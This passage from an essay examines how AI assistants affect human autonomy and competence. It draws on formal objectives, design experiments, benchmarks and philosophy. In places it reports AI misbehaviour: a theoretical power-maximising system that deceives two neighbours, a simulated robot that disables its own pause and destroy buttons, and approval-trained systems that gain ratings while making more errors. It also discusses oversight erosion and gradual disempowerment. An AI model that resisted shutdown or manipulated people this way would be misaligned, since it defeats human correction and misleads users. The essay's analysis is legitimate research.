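Heitzig and Potham's analysis of this system is mostly theoretical. In the 2025 paper, they also trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from most of the other squares. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is a good illustration of how a system can help someone without guessing their goal, but a test with one person and one door gives little evidence of how such a system would treat a whole office.

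### More options, less autonomy

A person's score depends heavily on how finely one divides the goals. Suppose an assistant lets the man decide whether his letter to his brother apologises, but offers only one typeface. He has two options, or 1 bit. A second assistant makes the decision about the apology for him but offers 64 typefaces, which gives him 6 bits. By this measure he has far more power with the second assistant, although it has taken over the only decision that matters to him.

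Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others and that this can distort the score. As a middle ground, they suggest that the system gradually learn which goals a person is likely to have and give those more weight. That would help with the typefaces, but the system would again be guessing at people's goals, which the approach was meant to avoid.

An objective that rewards options also fits badly with choices that close options off. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they probably won't, because harm would reduce their power later. A monk's lifelong vow of obedience also reduces his later power, so by the same reasoning the system would make such vows easy to take mainly for people it predicts are unlikely to take them.

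People can even gain power in this sense by believing something false. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to help repair a shared road only if they expect the other to help. If a system falsely told each of them that the other had already agreed, both would help, and the repaired road would let them reach more of their goals. Heitzig and Potham list this kind of manipulation as a possible effect of their objective. They say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased people's overall power, but they also suggest a penalty to discourage it.

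Anyone who cares about autonomy should want that penalty, because each neighbour acted on a belief that the system planted. Sharma and colleagues call this situational disempowerment. The neighbours may be glad to have the road, but they didn't understand the terms on which they decided to repair it.

### Power that depends on the assistant

The biggest gap in how the objective treats competence is in $C_g$, the probability that a person attains a goal. Heitzig and Potham calculate $C_g$ for a world in which the AI system is running and helping her, so a goal she can reach only with its help counts as much as one she could reach alone.

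In a hypothetical example, the trainee can write four kinds of program before she gets an assistant. After a year with it, she can reliably produce eight kinds with its help, but only two of them on her own.

| | Programs she can produce | Power as the objective measures it | Programs she can write alone | Power without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| After a year | 8 | 3 bits | 2 | 1 bit |

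Her measured power has risen by 1 bit while her power without the assistant has fallen by 1 bit. If the company withdrew the assistant the next day, she would have half as many options as when she started.

A system with this objective has some reason to teach, because people who make fewer mistakes reach more of their goals. If the person with six options learned to pick the right one 80% of the time instead of 60%, her power would rise from 1.09 bits to about 1.94. Heitzig and Potham suspect, but haven't proved, that their system would teach people useful skills. But it gains nothing by teaching the trainee something it can do for her just as reliably, and in programming, that may soon include most of what she set out to learn.

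They do propose a remedy for dependence, which is to make the system assume that it might break down or turn against people. Whether this helps depends on how likely a breakdown has to be. Suppose that a second assistant teaches more and does less, so that after a year the trainee can produce seven kinds of program with it and four without it. Let $r$ be the probability that the assistant is available when she needs it. With $\zeta = 2$, the sums inside the logarithm are

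$$\text{does more: } 2 + 6r^2 \qquad\qquad \text{teaches more: } 4 + 3r^2$$

Teaching scores higher only if $r$ is below about 0.82, so the system would have to expect to be unavailable more than about 18% of the time. An assistant that goes down for a few hours a month is unavailable far less than that. Long breakdowns would count for more than this simple calculation suggests, since the full objective penalises periods in which people have little power. Designers could also make the system assume a much higher failure rate than the real one, but they would then be choosing the rate to reflect how much they value unaided ability. It would be more honest to put that value into the objective directly.

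Dependence also affects whether people can switch the system off. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually keeps the pause button working, but may disable it if it expects the person to press it often or to lose a lot of power during a pause. In most of the settings they considered, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. As the trainee's skills decline, she loses more whenever the system pauses, so it has more reason to stop her from pausing it. Her competence therefore helps her keep control of the system as well as write programs.

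### Better off without it?

Designers could instead compare what people can achieve with the system and without it. The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed such a test, called non-obstruction. The baseline is how well a person would do at a goal if she tried her hardest and the system had never been switched on. The system passes if, for every goal she might have, she does at least as well with it. The test doesn't require the system to maximise anything, and a gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another.

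If the list of goals includes only finished programs, the trainee's assistant passes, as long as the eight kinds of program she can now produce include the four she could write before. A list that protects her competence must also include the ability to write each kind herself. The assistant then fails, because she can no longer write two of those four kinds herself.

Adding the same goals to Heitzig and Potham's formula wouldn't be enough, because the formula lets new programs make up for lost skills. Before she had the assistant, the trainee could attain eight of these goals (four finished programs and four unaided abilities), which gives a score of 3 bits. After a year with it, she can attain ten (eight finished programs and two unaided abilities), so her score rises to 3.3 bits.

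Under non-obstruction, a beginner must end up at least as able as she would have become without the assistant, so leaving her skill unchanged isn't enough.

The test is too strict to use as it stands. Some people might want to get through life without ever dealing with an AI system, and no assistant can pass if that goal is on the list. The test can also rule out good advice. Suppose the trainee doesn't yet know whether she wants to be a programmer or a designer, and her course is ideal for programming but poor for design. Another course is 99% as good for programming and far better for design. If hearing about it would lead her to switch, an assistant that has to pass the test can't tell her, because the switch would leave her slightly worse off as a programmer.

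Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to think about alignment, not as a rule for choosing actions, because it would be extremely hard to compute. Carey and Everitt (2023) formally analyse non-obstruction in *Human Control*, along with corrigibility, which requires a system to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her. They define a version of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and show that it implies people retain their autonomy. This approach protects autonomy through a rule about the system's behaviour, so nobody has to measure how much autonomy people have.

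The comparison behind non-obstruction is still useful on a smaller scale. A company can make it for the skills people say they want to keep, even though it can't work out how well people would achieve every possible goal without its assistant.

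## How can assistants be designed to protect autonomy and competence, and at what cost?

Developers can train a model to follow written rules about reliance. They can also change the product around the model, for instance by making people attempt a task before they see an answer. Either way, many users who dislike the result can switch to another assistant.

### Rules that developers have written

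*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude is meant to consider what a person is asking for, her deeper goals, the unstated standards a reply should meet, her autonomy and her well-being. Respecting her autonomy means accepting her decisions about her own life and work. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should then try to fix it her way.

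Askell and colleagues consider reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. In discussing honesty, the authors also favour independent thinking over reliance on Claude. But they don't regard an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, and they reject paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

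These rules still leave the hardest decision to Claude, which must balance the trainee's wish to learn against her request for a finished program. Anthropic chose this deliberately because it thinks good judgement works better than fixed rules in unforeseen situations, though it concedes that relying on judgement makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. Companies that build products on Claude can also change some of its defaults, so the trainee's employer could probably set it up to give her only hints.

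OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which defines how the company's models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, emphasised intellectual freedom, meaning that AI should help people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. The model has to balance this freedom with precautions against harm.

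OpenAI has a more specific standard for emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal reports that the company defines such reliance as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond by encouraging contact with real people and professional help. The model has to judge from a conversation whether an attachment is unhealthy. Neither of our two people meets this definition, because the trainee isn't attached to her assistant and the man is using his to contact his brother.

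### Do models behave accordingly?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and reported that the new one gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. But OpenAI set the standard and ran the evaluation itself, with clinicians reviewing replies. A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many bad replies remain, since a fall from 10% to 2% and a fall from 1% to 0.2% are both 80% reductions.

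Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) tested models from several developers with HumanAgencyBench. They used language models to write simulated user requests, check them and grade the assistants' replies. The benchmark has six dimensions:

- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding value manipulation
- correcting misinformation
- deferring important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

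Support for human agency was low to moderate, and varied a lot between developers and dimensions. More capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. A model with a good average can therefore still have a weakness that matters a great deal to someone trying to work out what he thinks of his brother.

The scores depend on what the grading model counts as support, and simulated users can't lose a skill. The benchmark also predates Anthropic's January 2026 document, so it doesn't show whether models trained on that document follow it.

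### Thinking before seeing the answer

Designers can build the protection into the product rather than rely on the model's judgement. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept an AI system's advice. They asked 199 people to decide how to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's recommendation. Others had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. The comparison groups either saw the recommendation immediately with an explanation or had no AI.

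People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with the forcing designs than when they only got an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The designs also brought more benefit to people who enjoy thinking hard, so they may be least helpful to the people most inclined to defer.

AI advice can improve people's decisions without teaching them to make better ones on their own. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) ran three experiments with similar tasks and simulated AI advice. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing made better decisions than people without help, but they learned nothing measurable. The same was true of people who chose first and saw the advice afterwards. People who got an explanation without a recommendation, and had to work out the answer themselves, also made better decisions, and they were the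 only ones who learned.

This suggests that asking the trainee to guess before she sees the finished program may not teach her much. She may do better if the assistant explains the method and lets her write the program herself. But choosing a healthier ingredient takes seconds, and an explanation that is enough for that task may leave a beginning programmer stuck.

### Modes that hold back the answer

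Several companies now offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which use guiding questions to support the user's own reasoning. The best evidence for this approach comes from tutors that researchers built, such as the one in the Turkish trial that gave hints and avoided the harm to exam scores. Results from these tutors don't show how well a commercial mode works when students can switch it off.

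*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews two problems with assistants that withhold answers. Withholding answers can demotivate weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and users may switch to an unrestricted assistant when one is available.

Assistants that withhold ready-made help may lose what students value most about AI. In *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education*, Shao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 206 engineering students, who thought that chatbots helped them most by relieving their sense of failing and saw smaller benefits for autonomy. These are students' impressions rather than measured effects, but they suggest why someone who already feels incompetent might abandon a tutor that answers every question with another question.

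### Telling people how they use the assistant

In an August 2026 experiment with 704 adults in the UK, Maier and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on AI without withholding any help. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, everyone outside the control group could use an assistant that explained how to approach a problem by default and gave the complete answer only when asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

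The researchers tested two additions to the assistant, separately and together. The first, metacognitive feedback, was meant to help people notice and manage their own thinking. After each problem, a language model described how the participant had used the assistant and what that meant for her practice, and suggested something to notice about her understanding. It didn't tell her to ask for less help.

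The second addition was a reward in points, which had no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had not used the AI or had used it only for guidance, 5 if she had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if she had asked for the complete answer.

| Group | Problems where people asked for the complete answer | Correct in practice | Correct in the test | Effort in practice (out of 9) |
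|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% | 7.6 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 77% | 62% | 7.6 |
| With feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% | 7.2 |
| With reward | 15% | 74% | 58% | 7.8 |
| With both | 10% | 78% | 64% | 7.5 |

With the groups combined, people who got feedback asked for complete answers on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for people who didn't. They also got about 66% of the test right, compared with 60%. In the researchers' statistical model, feedback roughly halved the odds that a given person asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51).

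In the group with feedback only, 38% of people asked for at least one complete answer, about the same as with the assistant alone. But people with feedback were less likely to do it again immediately. After asking for one answer, they asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

The reward had no significant effect on requests for answers or on test scores, but it made people use the assistant less overall. Maier and colleagues suggest that it discouraged people from seeking any help, even useful help, without showing them how to use help well.

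These results are promising but fragile. The researchers predicted the direction of each effect in advance and used one-sided tests. With the more common two-sided test, both effects of feedback would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test came immediately after practice, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. People with feedback did no better than people who had practised without AI, so at best the feedback prevented a loss.

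It is also unclear why the feedback worked. If it gave people a more accurate view of their own ability, they should have become better at predicting their test scores, but their predictions were not significantly better. Perhaps people asked for fewer answers because a message after every problem made them feel watched. Feeling watched might still help them learn, but it would be a less attractive way to support their autonomy.

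The assistant alone didn't significantly lower test scores, though assistants had in several earlier experiments. Maier and colleagues think this may be because people had to ask explicitly for the answer. Fewer than 40% of those with the plain assistant ever did, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' experiment said they had mainly wanted answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because no group had an assistant that gave complete answers unasked.

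### Warnings, separate roles and practice

Most of this research is about learners. Buijsman and colleagues focus more on professionals, such as doctors who use AI to make decisions. They argue that autonomy within a field depends on skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgements in that field) and on forming one's own values about the work, and that AI can erode both.

A doctor's competence suffers immediately if she can't tell when the system is likely to be wrong, because she then trusts it too much or too little. It also suffers later if she loses skill or confidence. Values are harder to protect because people may not notice them changing. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with an assistant that was biased for or against it. Their writing tended to reflect the bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed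 the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it contradicted that view.

One of their remedies is to tell people when there is a reason to doubt the system. They discuss NarxCare, which screens patients' medication purchases to predict whether someone requesting opioids may be addicted. The record can include painkillers that a patient bought for a pet. Suppose a woman asks for pain relief after an operation and gets a high risk score because her dog was ill last year:

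1. Without a warning, her doctor sees the score but not what is wrong with it. She may refuse the prescription.
2. With a warning, a second program points out that some of the prescriptions came from a vet. The doctor can ask about the dog and decide how much weight the score deserves.
3. The doctor then has to be free to act on her judgement. Buijsman and colleagues report that doctors who prescribe more than the system advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence.

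The warning supports the doctor's competence by giving her something to reason about. It helps little if the third step fails, because she then understands the mistake but has to go along with it. In that case, the hospital or regulator has to change how it treats disagreement, because changing the screen isn't enough. Warnings can also mislead, because some people may really be misusing a pet's painkillers. And a doctor who sees a warning on every case will start to ignore the warnings.

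Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they lack empirical evidence for such warnings. They are more cautious about explanations of how the AI reached its answer, because popular explanation techniques haven't improved people's decisions.

Another remedy is to give the person and the AI system separate roles. People find it hard to stay alert when their main job is to correct a machine that is usually right. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system replaced the usual two radiologists. They examined the images independently, and either could flag a possible cancer. This saved work and found more cancers. The radiologist read every image without AI advice, so she kept practising. But the study measured cancer detection and doesn't show how the arrangement would affect her skill over several years.

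When people and AI have to share a task, as they often do in programming, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to keep up their training. To protect values, they suggest "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt reflection, along with systems that adapt to the user's values. But adapting to those values could undermine reflection. For example, an assistant that adapts to a user's resentment of his brother may make it harder for him to question it.

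### Choice on the screen and choice in a life

A designer who counts the choices on a screen can easily miss how a product affects the rest of someone's life. *Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (Calvo, Peters and Ryan, 2018) proposes assessing six "spheres of experience" and points out that a product can support psychological needs in one sphere while undermining them in another.

For example, the man's email program might offer to write his letters in 12 tones, with a slider for warmth:

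| Sphere | What a designer would ask about the letter-writing tool |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Did he choose it, or did it appear in his email one morning? |
| Interface | Can he control the tone, and turn the tool off? |
| Task | Does the draft express what he wanted to say? |
| Behaviour | Does he keep in touch with his family in a way he endorses? |
| Life | After a year, does he feel that these relationships are his own? |
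| Society | Do people come to expect letters that nobody writes unaided? |

The slider would do well in the second row but might do badly in the fifth, which a company would miss if it tested only the interface.

Calvo and colleagues offer questionnaires to measure these effects, but they hadn't tested the designs of their two examples, Google Scholar and a tool that sorts posts on a mental health forum by urgency. The questionnaires also measure only how autonomous people feel, so they could miss that a year of letters had slowly changed the man's opinion of his brother. The approach still improves on counting buttons because it makes designers look for effects that appear only after months of use.

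### What the protection costs

Calvo and colleagues expect designers to learn how to support both productivity and people's psychological needs. The experiments provide some support for this view, but several protective designs have had measurable drawbacks.

People gave the worst ratings to the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance most. Maier and colleagues also cite a creativity experiment in which a language model asked people questions to draw out their own ideas instead of generating ideas for them. The ideas were as good and people still felt they owned them, but the work felt harder.

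**Time.** A 30-second wait before each recommendation is cheap for a doctor deciding whether to operate, and absurd for someone choosing a font.

Protecting autonomy and competence doesn't always reduce output. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey raised practice scores by more than the ordinary assistant did. In the fractions experiment, people with feedback did as well in practice as people with the assistant alone.

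Assistants that protect autonomy and competence may lose users. The Coach was the least popular kind of help in Zhu and colleagues' trading game. A company can also face commercial pressure when it makes its product less agreeable. When OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5 in August 2025, many users missed the older model's warmth, and the company soon restored that model for paying customers. That episode was about personality rather than skill, but a company has little reason to expect users to be more patient with an assistant that makes them do their own work.

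Metacognitive feedback has the best record so far. It left the complete answer available and didn't lower practice scores, and people who received it reported less effort than people with the reward. Separate roles in breast screening also avoided the usual trade-off, though few tasks are as easy to divide. The coding assistant that wrote only predictable code was popular, but nobody tested whether it preserved skill.

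Even the evidence on feedback comes from conditions that hide some of its drawbacks. Maier and colleagues paid participants the same however they performed, so nobody lost anything by working out a fraction alone. The trainee has a deadline, so she might welcome the first comment on her habits but turn the comments off within days.

### The program and the letter

The same design can do very different things for our two people.

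| Design | The trainee's program | The letter to the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule about reliance | Favours teaching her, because she said she wants to learn | Favours writing the draft, unless he has shown that he wants to write it himself |
| Complete answer only on request | She gets an explanation first, and the program if she asks again | He gets advice first, and a draft if he asks again |
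| Feedback on use | Tells her that the assistant wrote her last five database queries | Says little about a single letter, but could reveal a habit |
| Own attempt first | She sketches the program before she sees one | He says what he wants his brother to know |
| Study mode | Gives her hints until she switches it off | Treats a family quarrel as a writing exercise |
| Separate roles | She writes the code and the assistant looks for errors | He writes the letter and the assistant points out what may sound hostile |

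For the trainee, I would have the assistant explain by default, provide the finished program if she asks, and occasionally tell her how often she delegates, while she still has time to change that. Feedback once a day or once a week would probably be enough. The separate roles in the last row would give her more practice but take the most time, so they suit a training project better than a program due in the morning.

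Counting his requests would help the man much less, since a single letter can matter more to him than a hundred routine emails. The assistant could instead ask him a short question about what he wants to say. He could answer in one sentence, and the assistant would have his own thoughts to work from. If he answers that he isn't sure whether he is sorry, the assistant can leave the apology out of the draft and tell him that it did. If he ignores the question and asks for the letter again, the assistant should write it.

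## Does the case hold once AI decides and performs better than people?

Suppose AI systems come to write better programs than the trainee ever could and make better decisions than most people make for themselves. One reason to keep people able to judge and act is that they can notice when a system is wrong and correct it. This instrumental reason weakens as systems make fewer mistakes. The intrinsic reason is that directing one's own life and being good at things are valuable for their own sake, which doesn't depend on how often AI errs. But as AI improves, people who act on this reason by doing things themselves give up more in the quality of the results.

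### When a human check stops helping

Let $e$ be the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that a person catches, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that she overturns by mistake. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her checking improves the results when

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose a human reviewer catches half of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions. If the system errs 10% of the time, then for every 100 decisions she fixes 5 and spoils 1.8. If it errs only 1% of the time, she fixes 0.5 and spoils about 2, so people would be better off without her. She does as much good as harm when the error rate is just under 4%. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless correction, that threshold falls to about 0.4%. As systems improve, human checks therefore remain worth keeping for longest where errors are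 disastrous.

But someone has to establish that the system errs only 1% of the time. If an auditor examines $n$ randomly chosen decisions and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that

$$e < \frac{3}{n\,c}$$

If an auditor checks 3,000 of an AI's decisions and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the AI's error rate is 0.1%, assuming she catches every error. If she catches only a tenth of them, the limit rises to 1%. If nobody knows what share she catches, her clean report is very little evidence that the error rate is low.

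Human competence remains useful even when AI is reliable, as long as people need that competence to confirm the reliability. But this argument only calls for some good auditors, not for millions of users who could each do the work themselves. In some fields, people can also judge the results without having the skill, as a driver who can't navigate can still tell that she has arrived in the right town. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but they may miss the same errors as the first system, in which case someone has to check them too.

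### Overseers who lose the skill to oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with AI agents makes people catch fewer errors. They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over in a rare emergency.

They also describe a feedback loop. A tired user approves whatever sounds fluent. If developers count her approval as success, they train the next system to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, and she then checks even less. The system's approval ratings could rise while it makes more errors.

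Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older forms of automation, chatbots and users' own reports. It also combines two problems, loss of attention and loss of skill. An expert bored by her hundredth approval request has lost attention but not skill, and a break may restore her attention. Evidence that experienced people lose skill is weaker, as the colonoscopy studies showed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that people often deliberately relax their oversight of AI. Users adjusted it to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some realised only afterwards that they had been checking less, and one said their coding skills were "getting rusty".

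The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular work without AI and "canaries", known errors that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. Canaries would give auditors an estimate of $c$, which they otherwise lack. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge their staff.

They answer the objection that better alignment will make oversight obsolete by arguing that nobody has demonstrated the necessary advances, and that training on approval can't produce those advances if the people who approve have stopped looking carefully. Future systems may still be reliable, but users' approval would be poor evidence of it.

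### How reasonable delegations add up

An AI system can change its user's goals even while doing exactly what she wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this is likely even without error or deception, because people with simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy.

Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated person who chooses among four options 10,000 times. All four pay equally well in the long run, and the value she places on each drifts at random. On her own, she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an assistant that recommends the option it expects her to value most and also nudges that option's value by 1/200 of the size of the random drift. With the assistant, she ends up choosing one option almost every time.

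Such a small nudge can matter because random changes partly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. If a typical random change has a size of 1, 10,000 of them usually move a value by about 100. If 10,000 nudges of 0.005 all favour the same option, they move it by 50. Each nudge also makes the next one more likely to favour that option.

The researchers built this influence into the model, so they haven't shown that real assistants have it. The simulated person also earned more with the assistant than without it. She lost alternatives she no longer cared about, which would hurt her if circumstances changed and one of them became the better choice. A strict limit on how far the assistant could shift any value preserved these alternatives. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should give human agency its own term in a system's objective, rather than expect it to follow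 from doing what people intend.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, study groups instead of individuals. They look at decisive coalitions, the sets of members who can settle a decision if they agree. Take a hypothetical hiring committee of five people that decides by majority:

| Change | Smallest groups that can decide | Mechanism |
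|---|---|---|
| None | 10 groups of three, all human | – |
| Two people leave, and AI does their work without a vote | 3 groups of two, all human | Human disenfranchisement |
| AI systems take two of the five seats | 10 groups of three, only one of them all human | AI enfranchisement |
| Five people vote, but only on candidates an AI system has shortlisted | 10 groups of three, all human | AI agenda control |

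Agenda control is the hardest to notice because the committee still has all its votes but never hears of the candidates the AI system left out. In the model, the erosion ends when a single smallest coalition can decide everything.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, yet thousands or millions of them can leave no human really deciding anything. For example, suppose a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist each independently catch half of a prescribing system's errors, so that 12.5% get past all three. Each considers dropping her own check, assuming that the other two will continue and the share will rise to 25%. The time saved may justify that increase, but if all three reason this way and stop checking, every error gets through.

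Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep the necessary expertise. Human competence then serves as a backup. A hospital may want pharmacists who can take over again even if it rarely needs them to, much as it keeps a generator. The argument is strongest where a failure would be sudden and leave no time to retrain people.

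### Running one's own life and running the world

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry to whole societies. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and those citizens tend to have less influence. Profits from AI could have the same effect everywhere. People might grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrank. In the worst case, they might be unable to meet their basic needs.

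None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Fixing the problem in one area can also move it to another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out the resistance that would slow them down. People who expect to lose their influence may organise long before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They answer that firms and states that hold back will lose to those that don't, and that AI makes protest easier to predict and suppress. Their answer is strongest late in the process, but Jedlička's objection is more convincing for the early years, when workers can still strike and voters can still remove a government.

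Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument is only a weak reason to design assistants that protect individual users' skills. A programmer who writes code by hand in her spare time is competent, but her skill gives her no bargaining power if her employer can get better code for less. A country whose people all kept their skills this way could still lose control of its economy.

Conversely, people could let assistants choose their meals, holidays and investments, yet keep firm control of AI through elections, courts and well-trained inspectors. Each voter has only a say in what happens, so voting isn't the same as running one's own life. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, defend the idea that citizens can still be autonomous together, as joint authors of their political affairs. But people can have this political autonomy without running their own private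 lives, and vice versa.

### A wiser manager

Suppose these practical worries are resolved because the system is reliable, independent experts can confirm that it is, and people can dismiss it whenever they like. In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), the philosopher Mikhail Valdman considers someone who lets a wiser party run her life according to her own values. He uses the case to question whether governing oneself is valuable for its own sake.

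The manager follows her ideals rather than its own. If she cares most about music and her friends, it arranges a life with more of both than she would have had on her own. She keeps her authenticity and gives up only her choice autonomy.

She may lose a way of forming those values. People often discover what they care about by having to choose, as the man may find out whether he is sorry while writing to his brother. A manager that acts only on her current values could stop her from developing new ones, and a manager that acts on the values it predicts she will have partly decides who she becomes. Valdman's defender can reply that a wise manager would leave her the choices that help her grow. But those choices would then matter because of their effect on her values, which is still an instrumental reason.

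A stronger reply is that some acts are hers only if she decides on them. If a manager chooses an apology for her that she would have been too proud to make, it isn't quite hers, however well it matches her values. The same goes for forgiving someone or keeping a promise that requires great sacrifice. Few people would say this about choosing an insurance policy. So the case against the manager is strong for a few kinds of decision and weak for most others.

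### What people say about the experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a related case, an experience machine that would give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. He thought that they should refuse, because they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. Much of this objection doesn't apply to Valdman's manager, since the friends and the music are real.

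Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would bring about in the world whatever results a person would have produced. He was disturbed by machines that live people's lives for them. The result machine is much closer to an assistant that does everything its user would have done, only better.

Experiments on the original case have had mixed results. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of the people he asked would refuse to enter the machine. But in an earlier study, Felipe De Brigard (2010) told participants that they were already in one and asked whether they wanted to leave. Roughly half wanted to stay when they were told nothing about their real life, and 87% did when they were told that they were really prisoners. People may therefore reject the machine largely because they prefer the life they are used to, an explanation philosophers call the status quo objection.

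The objection weakens Nozick's evidence but doesn't overturn it. People who chose to leave a pleasant, familiar life for an unknown real one can't have been favoring the status quo, though some may have been curious. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people were much more willing to take a pill that improved how well they functioned than to enter the experience machine. Apparently, many people welcome help with living better but don't want to replace their lives with a simulation.

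The same bias would affect answers about Valdman's manager. Someone who has always made her own decisions may be horrified by the offer, but someone who grew up with a manager may be just as horrified at losing one. It would be fairer to describe a stranger who has spent half his life with a manager and half without one, and ask which half went better for him.

### Skill that nobody needs

If AI writes better programs, the case for supporting competence also faces a problem, because the trainee's skill may no longer be useful to anyone. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement is a difficult process that competently leads to a product, and that the product needn't be worth anything. On her account, the achievement's value comes largely from the exercise of will and reason. Thomas Hurka similarly finds value in reaching difficult goals. *Games and the Good* (2006)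 uses games as the model, since a game's goal, such as getting a golf ball into a hole, has no value in itself.

On these views, a program that the trainee struggled to write keeps its value even if an AI system could have written it in seconds, because the system's ability doesn't make the program any easier for the trainee to write.

But AI that performs better does change why a trainee would write a program herself. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Once AI can write the program for her, writing it herself fits that definition. Suits thought that in a utopia where machines met every need, people would still build houses and do science, but as games. But at the end of the book, its main character, the Grasshopper, imagines that these people can't bear the thought that their lives are only games,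 so they begin to convince themselves that handmade houses are better than the machines' houses.

Chess is the best-known example of a skill that people still practise after computers surpassed them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and by the end of 2022 the site Chess.com had 100 million registered members. Players use chess programs to improve, but consider it cheating to use one during a game. But Lee Sedol, who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go in 2016, retired three years later and said that even the best human player now faced an opponent that nobody could beat.

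Chess was never useful, though, so its players didn't lose a useful role when computers surpassed them. A programmer or a nurse may have worked hard because other people needed the result. Once AI does the work better, a defender of achievement can still point to the difficulty of the nurse's work, but patients no longer get better because of her.

Nick Bostrom explores this loss in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He distinguishes a world in which people no longer need to work from one in which even shopping, exercising and raising children serve no practical purpose, because machines can provide the same benefits more effectively. Some purposes could survive even in the second world, since people can want something from a particular person. A grandmother who wants to see her grandson doesn't want a better visitor in his place. For the same reason, the man's brother may prefer a clumsy letter that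 the man wrote himself, however much AI improves.

### Living under a benevolent superior

Valdman's manager works for someone who can dismiss it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers what happens when people can't dismiss the AI. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to answer to the other's interests and opinions. A dog whose kind owner lets it roam the house is still not free, because the owner could lock the door at any time.

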